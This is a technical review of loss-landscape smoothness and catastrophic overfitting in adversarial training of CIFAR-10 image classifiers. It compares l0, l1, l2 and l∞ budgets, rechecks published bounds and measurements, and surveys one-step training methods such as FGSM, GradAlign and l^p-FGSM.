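A leftover constant in an upper bound does not prove that the gradient jumps. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* raises this objection to the bound of Liu and colleagues, which ignores how the worst perturbation depends on the weights. If that perturbation never moves more than $C$ times as far as the weights do, the gradient changes by at most

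$$(L_{\theta\theta} + C L_{\theta x})\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|,$$

and the loss is smooth. The question is then how the worst perturbation moves, and the answer depends on the norm.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst l2 perturbation is the weight vector rescaled to length ε, with its sign set by the label. It changes smoothly with the weights except at the origin, where the weights have no direction, so the loss has a kink only there. Under l∞, each entry of the perturbation depends on the sign of one weight, so it stays fixed until that weight changes sign, then jumps by 2ε. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, find the same pattern in linear regression, and add that l1 kinks occur where weights tie in absolute value, because the attacker then switches from perturbing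 one input coordinate to another.

The top-$k$ rule extends this to l0. In a linear model, a kink occurs where the last pixel the attacker chooses ties with the first one left out. Crossing the tie restores one pixel and changes another, which alters up to six values by up to 1 each and moves the perturbation by a Euclidean distance of up to √6 ≈ 2.4. A smaller kink occurs when a weight changes sign inside a chosen pixel. Under l1 with pixel limits, a tie swaps two single values and moves the perturbation by up to √2 ≈ 1.4, while a sign change under l∞ moves it by 0.063.

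In a linear model, a single l0 kink can be about 40 times as large as an l∞ kink, but less than twice as large as an l1 kink. The size of an l0 kink is the same for a budget of one pixel as for 120. The number of kinks matters too, and under an l∞ budget the loss can have one for each of the 3,072 weights.

Deep networks have no such formula, but *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* proves some local results. If the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the budget, at a peak where the loss curves downward in every direction, it moves smoothly under small changes in the weights, whatever the norm. On the edge of an l2 budget, it still moves smoothly under a similar condition. The proof does not extend to the edge of an l∞ budget, because that edge has corners.

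In these results, the upper bound on the gradient's rate of change is $L_{\theta\theta} + L_{\theta x}^2/c$, where $c$ measures how sharply the input landscape curves at the peak. Flattening the input landscape makes $c$ smaller and the bound larger. A method that flattens the input landscape to make one-step attacks more accurate could therefore make the weight landscape rougher, though a larger bound doesn't guarantee this.

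The local results also stop applying when the input landscape has several peaks. As the weights change, a different peak can become the highest, which makes the perturbation jump even under l2. An l0 budget adds more competing peaks because each choice of pixels has its own best colours. In a deep network, two quite different choices can give the same loss, and changing the weights past that point can replace all the perturbed pixels at once.

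### The bound for l0 training

Zhong and colleagues adapt the analysis of Liu and colleagues to compare l0 with the other budgets. The network computes a score, or logit, $f_i$ for each class and then turns the logits into probabilities $h_i$. Zhong and colleagues assume that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes each logit by at most $L_\theta d$ and the logit's weight gradient by at most $L_{\theta\theta} d$. They also assume that moving the input by $d$ changes the logit and its weight gradient by at most $L_x d$ and $L_{\theta x} d$, respectively.

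From the limit $L_\theta$ they prove that the adversarial loss is continuous. With an ordinary label, it changes by at most $2L_\theta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$. (They use one symbol for the exact maximum and for the loss that a real attack finds, but the proof covers only the exact maximum.) Adding the assumptions about gradients gives their main bound:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta,$$

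where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst perturbations at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

The proof starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_j h_j\nabla_\theta f_j - \sum_i y_i\nabla_\theta f_i.$$

Both sums are averages of the logit gradients, one weighted by the predicted probabilities and the other by the label $y$. To compare the gradients at the two settings, Zhong and colleagues first change the perturbation from $\delta_1$ to $\delta_2$ while holding the weights at $\theta_1$, then change the weights to $\theta_2$.

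When the perturbation changes, the label average changes by at most $L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|$. The change in the prediction average is harder to track because the probabilities and the logit gradients both change. Zhong and colleagues instead use the fact that no logit gradient is longer than $L_\theta$. Any average of these gradients is therefore also no longer than $L_\theta$, and two such averages differ by at most $2L_\theta$. Changing the weights adds $L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$ and another $2L_\theta$ in the same way, and the bound is the sum of all four terms.

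The response of a ReLU unit has a corner at zero, so networks with these units violate the assumptions about gradients. For these networks, Zhong and colleagues add two further constants to the bound, as Liu and colleagues did. The clean loss of a ReLU network already has kinks, so adversarial training adds to existing roughness.

### What the constant term can prove

Zhong and colleagues conclude from their bound that the adversarial loss is no longer smooth and that its gradient can jump between neighbouring weights. But the same argument leaves a constant even without an attack. If both perturbations are zero, only the change of weights remains, and the bound is

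$$L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2L_\theta.$$

They use exactly this bound for clean images when they analyse a loss that mixes clean and attacked images. But the clean loss is smooth under their own assumptions, because it is a smooth function of logits whose gradients change at a limited rate. The constant appears because they chose not to track the prediction average, so it does not prove a discontinuity.

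The bound is also weaker than a much simpler one. The gradient is the difference of two averages, each of length at most $L_\theta$, so its length is at most $2L_\theta$. Any two gradients therefore differ by at most $4L_\theta$, whatever the weights, the perturbations or the norm. The published bound adds two terms to $4L_\theta$, so it is never tighter.

Tracking the prediction average removes the constant. Its change has two parts, one from the logit gradients and one from the probabilities. The probabilities together change by no more than the largest change in any logit, which $L_\theta$ and $L_x$ limit. With distances measured as Euclidean lengths, the result is

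$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le (2L_{\theta\theta}+L_\theta^2)\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + (2L_{\theta x}+L_\theta L_x)\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|.$$

For the clean loss, the last term is zero, so the bound goes to zero as the weights come together. For the adversarial loss, any jump has to come from $\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|$, the distance between the two worst perturbations. Zhong and colleagues base their comparison of norms on this distance.

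They also argue that a large constant leads to large gradients late in training, citing a theorem by Liu and colleagues. That theorem gives only an upper limit on how often large gradients occur, so it can't show that they do occur. Liu and colleagues' measurement over the last 2,000 updates is better evidence that large gradients persist, but it covers only l∞ budgets.

### How far apart two perturbations can be

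Zhong and colleagues compare the greatest possible $\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|$ under the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets. The comparison depends on how one measures the distance, because their assumptions can use any lq norm with q from 1 to infinity. These are the recomputed maxima for three choices:

| Budget | Sum of absolute differences | Euclidean length | Largest single difference |
|---|---|---|---|
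| l0, 120 pixels | 720 | 26.8 | 1 |
| l1, ε = 24 | 48 | 6.9 | 1 |
| l2, ε = 0.5 | 55.4 | 1 | 1 |
| l∞, ε = 8/255 | 192.8 | 3.5 | 0.06 |

The two perturbations can differ by at most 1 in any value, since both altered images have values between 0 and 1. Under l0, they can change separate sets of 360 values by 1 each, so 720 values differ by 1. Under l1, the sizes of the two perturbations add up to at most 48, so the Euclidean length of their difference is greatest when 48 values differ by 1. Under l∞, all 3,072 values can differ by 16/255. For a uniformly mid-grey image, the greatest Euclidean length under l0 falls to 19.0, which is still the largest of the four.

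Zhong and colleagues report a sum of absolute differences of 24 for l1, but their formula gives 48. They report 1 for l2 by putting the whole difference into a single value, which does not maximise the sum. Spreading a difference of Euclidean length 1 evenly over 3,072 values makes each about 0.018 and the sum √3072 ≈ 55.4. With both values corrected, the l0 sum is 15 times the l1 sum instead of 30 times, and 13 times the l2 sum instead of 720 times.

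The claim that the l0 distance is significantly larger in every norm fails when the norm is the largest single difference, where l0, l1 and l2 all reach 1. The ratio of the l0 distance to the l1 distance is $15^{1/q}$, which shrinks as the exponent q grows, from 15 for summed differences (q = 1) to 3.9 for Euclidean length (q = 2) and 1.3 at q = 10.

The l0 lead also depends on the number of pixels:

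| l0 budget | Sum of absolute differences | Euclidean length | Largest single difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 120 | 11.0 | 1 |
| 1 pixel | 6 | 2.4 | 1 |

Two one-pixel perturbations can differ in at most six values. Their maximum summed difference is 6, the lowest of all the budgets, and their maximum Euclidean distance is about 2.4, below those for l1 and l∞. An l0 budget needs at least 9 pixels to exceed all three other budgets in Euclidean distance, and at least 33 to exceed them in summed difference. Zhong and colleagues measure higher curvature for one-pixel training than for l1 or l∞ training. If maximum distance determined roughness, the curvature would be lower, so something else must account for it.

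### Why the ranking of bounds does not settle the ranking of roughness

A loss with a high upper bound on its roughness can still be smoother than one with a low bound. In the linear classifier, the l2 maximum is 1, but the perturbation never jumps at nonzero weights. The maximum for 120 pixels is 26.8, although an ordinary tie moves the perturbation by at most 2.4. To reach 26.8, two perturbations with no pixel in common would have to tie for worst at practically the same weights. That may happen in a deep network, but the budget alone does not determine how often.

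The constants that multiply the distance also depend on the network. Training under different budgets produces different networks, and $L_{\theta x}$, $L_\theta$ and $L_x$ may differ between them. In Euclidean length, the maximum distance under the l0 budget is 7.7 times the maximum under the l∞ budget, so the order of the bounds would reverse if the multiplier $2L_{\theta x}+L_\theta L_x$ were eight times as large for the l∞ network as for the l0 network. Zhong and colleagues compare the distances without estimating these constants.

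Perturbations that are far apart need not produce very different gradients. Two perturbations in different parts of an image can have nearly the same effect on the weights. No two gradients differ by more than $4L_\theta$, so extra distance stops mattering once the distance term reaches that limit. An l0 perturbation could jump several times as far as an l1 perturbation and change the gradient by the same amount.

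Training also averages the loss over many images, while the bound treats each image separately. A kink for one CIFAR-10 image adds only 1/50,000 of its size to the training-set average. The average becomes rough when many images switch perturbations over the same small change in weights and their gradients move in similar directions. Experiments would need to measure whether this happens more often in l0 training than in l1, l2 or l∞ training.

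## Measured roughness under the four norms

Zhong and colleagues trained a network under each norm and measured its roughness in three ways. They estimated the curvature of the weight landscape, plotted the loss along its two most curved directions, and compared the weight gradients that one-step and multi-step attacks produce. The l0 network was by far the roughest on all three measures. It was also the only one of the four that had collapsed, and collapse alone can roughen a loss landscape.

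### How to measure roughness

The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights form a matrix $H$, the Hessian. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, a move of length $t$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the loss by about

$$t\,g^\top v + \tfrac12 t^2\,v^\top H v.$$

The second term is largest when $v$ is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue gives the worst-case curvature.

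PreActResNet-18, the network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian $H$ has more than 10¹⁴ entries and is too big to write out. Software can still multiply $H$ by any vector $v$, because $Hv$ is the gradient of the number $g^\top v$. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses such products to measure the sharpness of language models. Power iteration starts with a random $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $Hv$, rescaled to length 1, until $v$ settles on the top eigenvector. If the second eigenvalue is 90% of the first, cutting the second eigenvector's share tenfold takes about 22 rounds. Repeating the process with the top eigenvector removed from $v$ gives the next eigenvector.

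An eigenvalue describes the loss at a single point, so it can miss a kink right next to it. In the one-weight model with ε = 0.6, the second derivative is 0.04 just left of the kink and 0.64 just right of it, and neither value measures the jump in slope between them. For deep networks, code usually computes the perturbations first and holds them fixed while it differentiates, so the eigenvalues leave out the changes in the worst perturbation that make the adversarial loss rough in theory.

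Eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the weights and of the loss. Some layers feed directly into batch normalisation, which rescales its input to a standard spread. Doubling the weights of such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature in those weights by four. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore measures each weight's movement relative to the weight's size. Liu and colleagues instead divided their eigenvalues by the average loss at randomly chosen weights to correct for the size of the loss. Zhong and colleagues describe neither correction.

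Some studies report the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, so positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) notes this problem and uses the root mean square of the diagonal entries instead. Reporting only the top eigenvalues avoids the cancellation but leaves out the other 11 million directions.

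Measured roughness also depends on when in training it is measured. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) finds that the top eigenvalue rises early in adversarial training and then oscillates with a downward trend. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024), which lowers the learning rate in stages, the eigenvalue stays small at first and is very large and still growing in the final stage. Which of two networks measures as rougher could therefore depend on when they are measured.

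A loss surface shows how the loss changes over weight shifts of finite size. Zhong and colleagues shift the weights by $\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the top two eigenvectors, and plot the loss for values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ up to about 0.05 in either direction. The plot can reveal kinks if the attack is rerun at every point. But it shows only two directions, chosen for their curvature, and Liu and colleagues saw no change in robust error along random ones. The height of the surface also depends on both slope and curvature. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes the same problem with its own measure, the largest rise in loss it can find near the weights, which reflects curvature alone only where the gradient is zero. Adversarial training under large budgets often ends with sizeable gradients.

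The gradient distance is

$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{one}},y)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{multi}},y)\|_2,$$

the difference between the weight gradient under a one-step attack and the one under a stronger attack. It is a direct measure of how far one-step training goes wrong at a given moment. But both gradients belong to the same weights, so it says little about how the loss changes as the weights move. It also grows with the size of the gradients, and Zhong and colleagues report it without dividing by that size.

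### The four networks

Zhong and colleagues used softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU, in their CIFAR-10 networks, so corners in the activation function cannot explain the results. This table gives the surfaces and gradient distances, with the l0 budget at a single pixel:

| Training budget | One-step training method | Collapsed | Labelled range of loss on the surface | Gradient distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
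| l0, 1 pixel | sAT | yes | 20 to 60 | 15.8 |
| l1, ε = 24 | Fast-EG-l1 | no | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.00091 |
| l2, ε = 0.5 | PGD with one step | no | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.00036 |
| l∞, ε = 8/255 | GradAlign | no | 0.98 to 1.08 | 0.00067 |

The loss ranges come from the labels on the plots' colour scales, so the true extremes may lie slightly outside them.

The ten largest eigenvalues are higher for the one-pixel l0 network than for the other three networks. They rise further as its training budget grows to 20, 40 and 120 pixels.

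Eigenvalues this large can destabilise training. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the loss falls at every step if the top eigenvalue stays below $2/\eta$. Zhong and colleagues finish training at a learning rate of 0.0005, where this threshold is 4,000. Their momentum setting of 0.9 raises the corresponding threshold on a quadratic loss to 7,600, still well below eigenvalues in the tens of thousands. The raw eigenvalue is the right measure here because the learning rate acts on the weights at their actual scale.

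The surfaces differ just as much. A shift of length 0.04 changes each weight by about 0.00001 (root mean square). Shifts of about this size raise the l0 loss into the tens, while the l1 loss changes by about 0.8, the l2 loss by about 0.15 and the l∞ loss by about 0.1. For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. A loss of 40 on an image means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

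Such extreme confidence inflates the loss. Doubling all of a network's logits would leave every prediction the same, but would raise a loss of 20 on a confidently misclassified image to about 40. The height of the l0 surface therefore partly reflects the size of the logits, which may differ greatly between the four networks.

The surfaces and eigenvalues roughly agree. If each surface were a parabola with no slope at its centre, the top two eigenvalues would have to add up to 50,000 to produce a rise of 40 at a corner 0.04 away in both directions. The sum would be about 1,000 for the l1 rise and less than 200 for each of the l2 and l∞ rises. These sums fit the scales of the plotted spectra.

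The surfaces do not get steadily higher as the l0 budget increases. Their colour labels reach 60 for one pixel, 50 for 20 pixels, 80 for 40 and 60 for 120. Zhong and colleagues say the roughness of these surfaces grows in proportion to the budget, but only the eigenvalues increase consistently.

The gradient distance for l0 is about 17,000 times the l1 distance, 24,000 times the l∞ distance and 44,000 times the l2 distance. Zhong and colleagues call this a difference of five orders of magnitude, but these ratios are between four and five orders of magnitude.

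The comparison also used unequal attacks, since the strong l0 attack, sPGD, ran for 10,000 steps and the strong attacks for the other norms ran for 100. It is also unclear whether Zhong and colleagues averaged the gradients over the training images before or after taking the distance. Averaging first would let differences between images cancel, which might explain why three of the distances are so small. Neither problem seems likely to produce a factor of 17,000 on its own, but the exact ratios don't mean much.

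### Collapse as an explanation

The one-pixel (l0) network must respond far more strongly to changes in the input than the other networks, unless averaging hid a similar response in them. Its possible perturbations are at most 2.4 apart, a lower maximum than under l1 or l∞, so the distance between them can't explain its roughness. Its gradient distance of 15.8 amounts to at least 6.4 per unit of input distance. The l∞ network would be as sensitive only if its one-step and multi-step perturbations were about 0.0001 apart, but flipping the sign of a single entry moves an l∞ perturbation by 0.063.

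Collapse would produce such a response. A collapsed network is typically nearly certain of the correct class under the one-step attack it trained on, so its predicted probabilities almost match the label and its weight gradient almost vanishes. It is typically confidently wrong under a stronger attack, which makes the gradient large. The gradient distance is then large whatever the norm.

Collapse also sharpens the weight landscape. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step l∞ attack at 16/255. They randomly perturbed the weights of five layers, one layer at a time, and plotted the change in loss before, during and after collapse. All five surfaces were flat when the network was most robust. The early layers sharpened first as the collapse began and ended up far sharper, while the later layers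 changed much less. The largest singular values of the early layers' weights, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled. The norm, network and training method stayed the same throughout, so they can't account for the change.

Collapse also changes the input landscape. *SORA* (2026) compares networks that collapsed under l∞ training on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images. In each case, the loss has a bump close to the original image and flattens out further along the FGSM direction. Ordinary training produces no such common pattern. Because collapse distorts both landscapes in l∞ networks, comparing one collapsed l0 network with three healthy networks likely overstates the effect of the norm.

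The training methods differ too. The l∞ network was trained with GradAlign, which penalises differences between the input gradients at nearby points. This makes one-step attacks more accurate, so it should directly reduce the gradient distance. Its effect on the eigenvalues is harder to predict, because a network can have a flatter input landscape and a rougher weight landscape. The l2 network had no such penalty and still had the smallest gradient distance of the four, so GradAlign can't fully explain the differences between the networks.

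An l0 network can apparently have a rough loss surface and stay robust, without collapsing. Zhong and colleagues also plotted surfaces for one-step l0 networks trained with 120 pixels and smoother losses. One version of sTRADES kept 55.4% robust accuracy under sAA, although the labels on its surface plot reach 50. Adding soft labels to another version raised robust accuracy to 61.4% and lowered the surface to about 15, which is still several times the height of the l1 surface.

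That evidence is limited because Zhong and colleagues do not say which loss the surfaces show, although they name the ordinary adversarial loss for the eigenvalues of these networks. If the surfaces show the sTRADES loss, which multiplies its term for stability under attack by 6, a height of 15 corresponds to a stability term of at most 2.5, which is no longer far from the l1 values. The 120-pixel budget is also far larger than the single pixel in the comparison of norms.

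### Separating the norm from the collapse

The cleanest test would compute the adversarial loss under all four budgets with one fixed set of weights, then measure the three kinds of roughness for each. Any difference would then come from the attack and its budget. Repeating this for networks trained under each of the norms, and for one trained on clean images, would show whether the ranking depends on the weights.

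The experimenter would also need collapsed and healthy networks under every norm to learn how training affects roughness. Existing methods can produce several of these, including a collapsed l∞ network from the set-up of Lin and colleagues and a healthy l0 network from 20-step sAT with a rule that stops the attack once it succeeds. If a collapsed l∞ network were as rough as a collapsed l0 network, and the healthy networks were equally smooth, collapse would explain the published difference. If healthy l0 networks were still much rougher than healthy l1 networks, the norm would have an effect of its own.

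These networks would need the same architecture, learning-rate schedule and activation function. In l∞ experiments with one training run per setting, Yu and colleagues found that changing only the activation's curvature changes the Hessian's diagonal, which shows the least curvature when the activation's curvature is intermediate. The perturbation budgets would also have to be comparable, for instance by raising the loss on a common reference network by the same amount. Several runs per norm would show how much the results vary by chance. Zhong and colleagues repeat some of their accuracy tests with different random seeds but report no repeats for the roughness measurements.

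The attack should run again at every set of weights, from the same random starting point, so that the surface reflects changes in the perturbation but not random noise. Liu and colleagues handled the noise by repeating their perturbation comparisons four times. It would help to report eigenvalues both raw and corrected for scale, and gradient distances relative to gradient size.

Measurements throughout training would show whether the loss gets rough before the collapse or only afterwards. Power iteration takes a lot of compute because every round needs another Hessian-vector product. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes critical sharpness, a substitute that needs less compute and uses the link between curvature and unstable training. This measure was designed for language models, and a jump in an adversarial loss might distort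 it.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, come closest to this design. They train WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with a single one-step rule and vary only the norm, from l2 to l∞. Training still collapses when p is 32 or more, though later than under l∞, while lower values prevent the collapse. But they keep ε at 8/255 for every norm, so the greatest Euclidean length of a perturbation grows from 0.03 under l2 to 1.74 under l∞. Changing the norm therefore changes both the shape and the size of the perturbation budget. They also don't measure the weight Hessian or test l1 or l0.

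No independent group appears to have repeated the four-norm comparison. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varies the norm between l1 and l2, but it measures the smoothness of the perturbation as an image, not of the loss landscape.

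## One-step training under l∞ and l2 budgets

Under the usual l∞ and l2 budgets, one gradient step raises the loss nearly as much as many steps do, but this can change within a few hundred weight updates. Researchers have attributed the change to the step length, the shape of the gradient, label information in the perturbations, and the path the weights take during training.

### Why one step is often enough

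Mehouachi and Jabari derive a condition for the l2 budget. The worst perturbation points along the gradient at the perturbed image, so it satisfies

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

An attack can search for the solution by putting $\delta = 0$ into the right-hand side, then putting in the result, and so on. The one-step l2 attack is the first round of this search. Convergence depends on

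$$K = \frac{2\varepsilon\|H\|}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $\|H\|$ is the greatest input curvature within the budget and $g$ is the gradient at the original image. If $K$ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $K/(2-K)$. At $K = 0.2$, a single step ends within 0.11ε of the worst perturbation. Larger budgets make $K$ larger, so on any curved loss the guarantee eventually runs out. It does not carry over to l∞, because an entry of the FGSM step jumps by 2ε when the matching gradient entry changes sign.

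For l∞, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear by its gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear there, and close to 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. A ResNet-18 starts training at about 0.85. For very wide networks with a single convolutional layer, they prove that random initial weights give an alignment of at least 0.5 whatever the budget. One-step training therefore begins under good conditions.

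In their CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, FGSM raised the loss nearly as much as PGD did until the collapse, when the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At budgets up to 6/255, all the training methods they compared, from plain FGSM to 10-step PGD, produced almost equally robust networks.

### How the step overshoots

A collapsed network often classifies an image correctly after the full FGSM step but misclassifies it after a shorter step in the same direction. Kim, Lee and Lee described this distortion in 2020. According to *SORA*, their remedy tries several fractions of the step and trains on the one that gives the lowest accuracy, which requires an extra forward pass for each fraction. *SORA* shows the same distortion in a network trained at 8/255, whose accuracy drops sharply for a step of 2/255 but stays high for a step of 6/255.

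A parabola shows how this can happen. Let $p = \operatorname{sign}(g)$ be the FGSM direction. For a step of size $\alpha$,

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^\top H p.$$

If the loss curves downward along $p$, it peaks at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1/(p^\top H p)$ and returns to its starting value at $2\alpha^*$. A step longer than $2\alpha^*$ makes the image easier to classify than the original. Training on such images does not lower the peak between them and the originals, but a multi-step attack with small steps can stop near that peak.

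This downward curve conflicts with an assumption of Mehouachi and Jabari, who observe that the loss becomes convex around training images within a few passes. If the loss were convex along the FGSM direction, the step would raise it by at least as much as the linear forecast, so an overshoot can happen only where convexity fails. The loss may still be convex in healthy networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse at 10/255 even in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Most of this filter's ReLU units had been off, but a little noise in the image switched on nearly half of them, which changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find particular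 filters that caused the collapse.

### Random starts and the length of the perturbation

Wong and colleagues found in 2020 that FGSM could train robust networks with a budget of 8/255 if the attack started from a random point within the budget. The attack then took a step of 10/255 and clipped the total perturbation back to the budget. They suggested that this helped by making the perturbations more varied.

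Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea with 10-step PGD, pushing every entry of each perturbation to ε or −ε before training on it. This removed the variation in the entries' magnitudes, but robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For $d$ input values and a step size of $\alpha = a\varepsilon$, the root mean square length is

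$$\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac{a^2}{2}-\tfrac{a^3}{6}}.$$

With $a = 1.25$, as in Wong and colleagues' recipe, this length is 0.89 times that of the FGSM perturbation. The bound on the curvature error grows with the square of the length, so it falls by about a fifth. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gives perturbations of about the same length, so it should work equally well if length is what matters. With early stopping in all three cases, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with random starts and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

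Random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but training still collapsed at 10/255, where robust accuracy was zero. Two-step PGD and "free" training also collapsed in these experiments, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM.

N-FGSM, introduced by de Jorge and colleagues in 2022, is hard to reconcile with the length explanation. As *SORA* describes it, the attack adds noise of up to 2ε to each value, takes a step of ε from there, and never clips the result to the budget. If the noise is unrelated to the step, the perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as under FGSM. The step over which the attack extrapolates from the noisy image is also as long as under FGSM. Yet in tests by Mehouachi and Jabari at 16/255, models trained with N-FGSM kept 25.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while accuracy fell to zero for those trained with ordinary random starts.

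*SORA* interprets this as evidence that variety matters after all. The experiment with 10-step PGD does not rule that out, because a one-step attack may need variety even if a strong attack does not. Under either explanation, noise does not work in every case, since N-FGSM kept only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue.

Results for the same training method can also conflict. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a collapse with random starts but not with plain FGSM. In a comparison that started from pretrained networks, Mehouachi and Jabari found the opposite, with robust accuracy of 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% with random starts.

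### Training for gradient alignment

GradAlign is the direct remedy for a loss of alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty to the FGSM training loss,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty depends on the direction of the gradients and ignores their length. To reduce it, training has to differentiate an expression that already contains a gradient, which made FGSM training about three times slower on average.

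With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse, even at a budget of 32/255 or in runs of up to 200 epochs. The penalty did not prevent robust overfitting, the slow decline in robust test accuracy, so collapse and robust overfitting probably have different causes.

Others have not always reproduced this stability. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GradAlign collapses in all three runs at 16/255. Mehouachi and Jabari report 26.2% accuracy under PGD for GradAlign at the same budget with a larger network. The penalty weight may explain the difference, because a value that works at one budget can be too weak at another.

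### Changing the norm of the step

Mehouachi and Jabari argue that l∞ training collapses because its step is poorly suited to some gradients. FGSM moves every input value by the full ε, even where the slope is almost zero. If a few large entries dominate the gradient, most of the movement makes the perturbation longer but barely increases the predicted loss.

They measure this with a participation ratio, an idea from quantum mechanics, where it counts how many states an electron effectively occupies. Their version for gradients is

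$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2.$$

If $k$ entries of the gradient are equal in size and the rest are zero, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is exactly $k$. The angle between the l2 step and the l∞ step follows from it:

$$\cos\theta = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}.$$

This cosine also measures the efficiency of the FGSM step. The predicted gain per unit of Euclidean length is $\|g\|_1/\sqrt d = \|g\|_2\cos\theta$ for FGSM and $\|g\|_2$ for an l2 step. When a tenth of the gradient's entries are active, θ is about 72 degrees and FGSM gains less than a third as much as the l2 step. The curvature error does not shrink in proportion, so a concentrated gradient makes an overshoot more likely.

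Their l^p-FGSM attack uses the general one-step formula for lp budgets, with p between 2 and infinity. Each value moves in proportion to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. The table shows how far a value moves, relative to the value with the steepest slope, if its own slope is a thousandth as steep.

| p | Relative move at a thousandth of the slope | Greatest Euclidean length, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
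| 4 | 10% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 63% | 1.05 |
| 32 | 80% | 1.35 |
| ∞ | 100% | 1.74 |

The collapse begins at p = 32 on CIFAR-10 and at p = 16 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but a hundred classes. Training with p = 2 or p = 4 was stable, but the networks reached only 20% to 40% accuracy under l∞ PGD across the datasets tested.

A lower p also shortens the step, so the gain in stability may not come from the step's direction. The experiment with a 7/255 step suggests that shortening alone can help. But the maximum step length at a given p is the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it can't explain why CIFAR-100 collapses at lower p. Rescaling every step to the same Euclidean length and varying only p could separate the effects of length and direction.

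The participation ratio fell sharply when FGSM training collapsed, as the theory predicts. But concentration may not be the cause, since the change in the network could produce both the concentration and the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari also prove that adding independent noise to a gradient tends to raise its participation ratio if the noise is much larger than enough of the small entries. That might explain why noisy starts help, but they point out that noise in the image passes through the network and may not affect the gradient in this way.

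No single p worked well on every dataset, so they choose p separately for each image. Let $\rho_i = |g_i|/\|g\|_1$ be the share of entry $i$ in the gradient, and define

$$\Delta H = \sum_i \rho_i\log\rho_i - \frac1d\sum_i\log\rho_i.$$

This "entropy gap" is zero when all the entries are equal in size. With $q = p/(p-1)$, the cosine of the angle $\theta_p$ between the l2 step and the lp step is approximately

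$$\cos\theta_p \approx \cos\theta\,\big(1+(q-1)\Delta H\big).$$

The method picks $q$ so that the angle shrinks by a chosen fraction β, usually between 1% and 10%. With β at 4%, p is about 37 for a gradient with normally distributed entries, and about 17 for a more concentrated gradient whose entries have log-normal magnitudes and a participation ratio of about a tenth of $d$. The attack thus stays close to FGSM for spread-out gradients and moves away from it as they become more concentrated.

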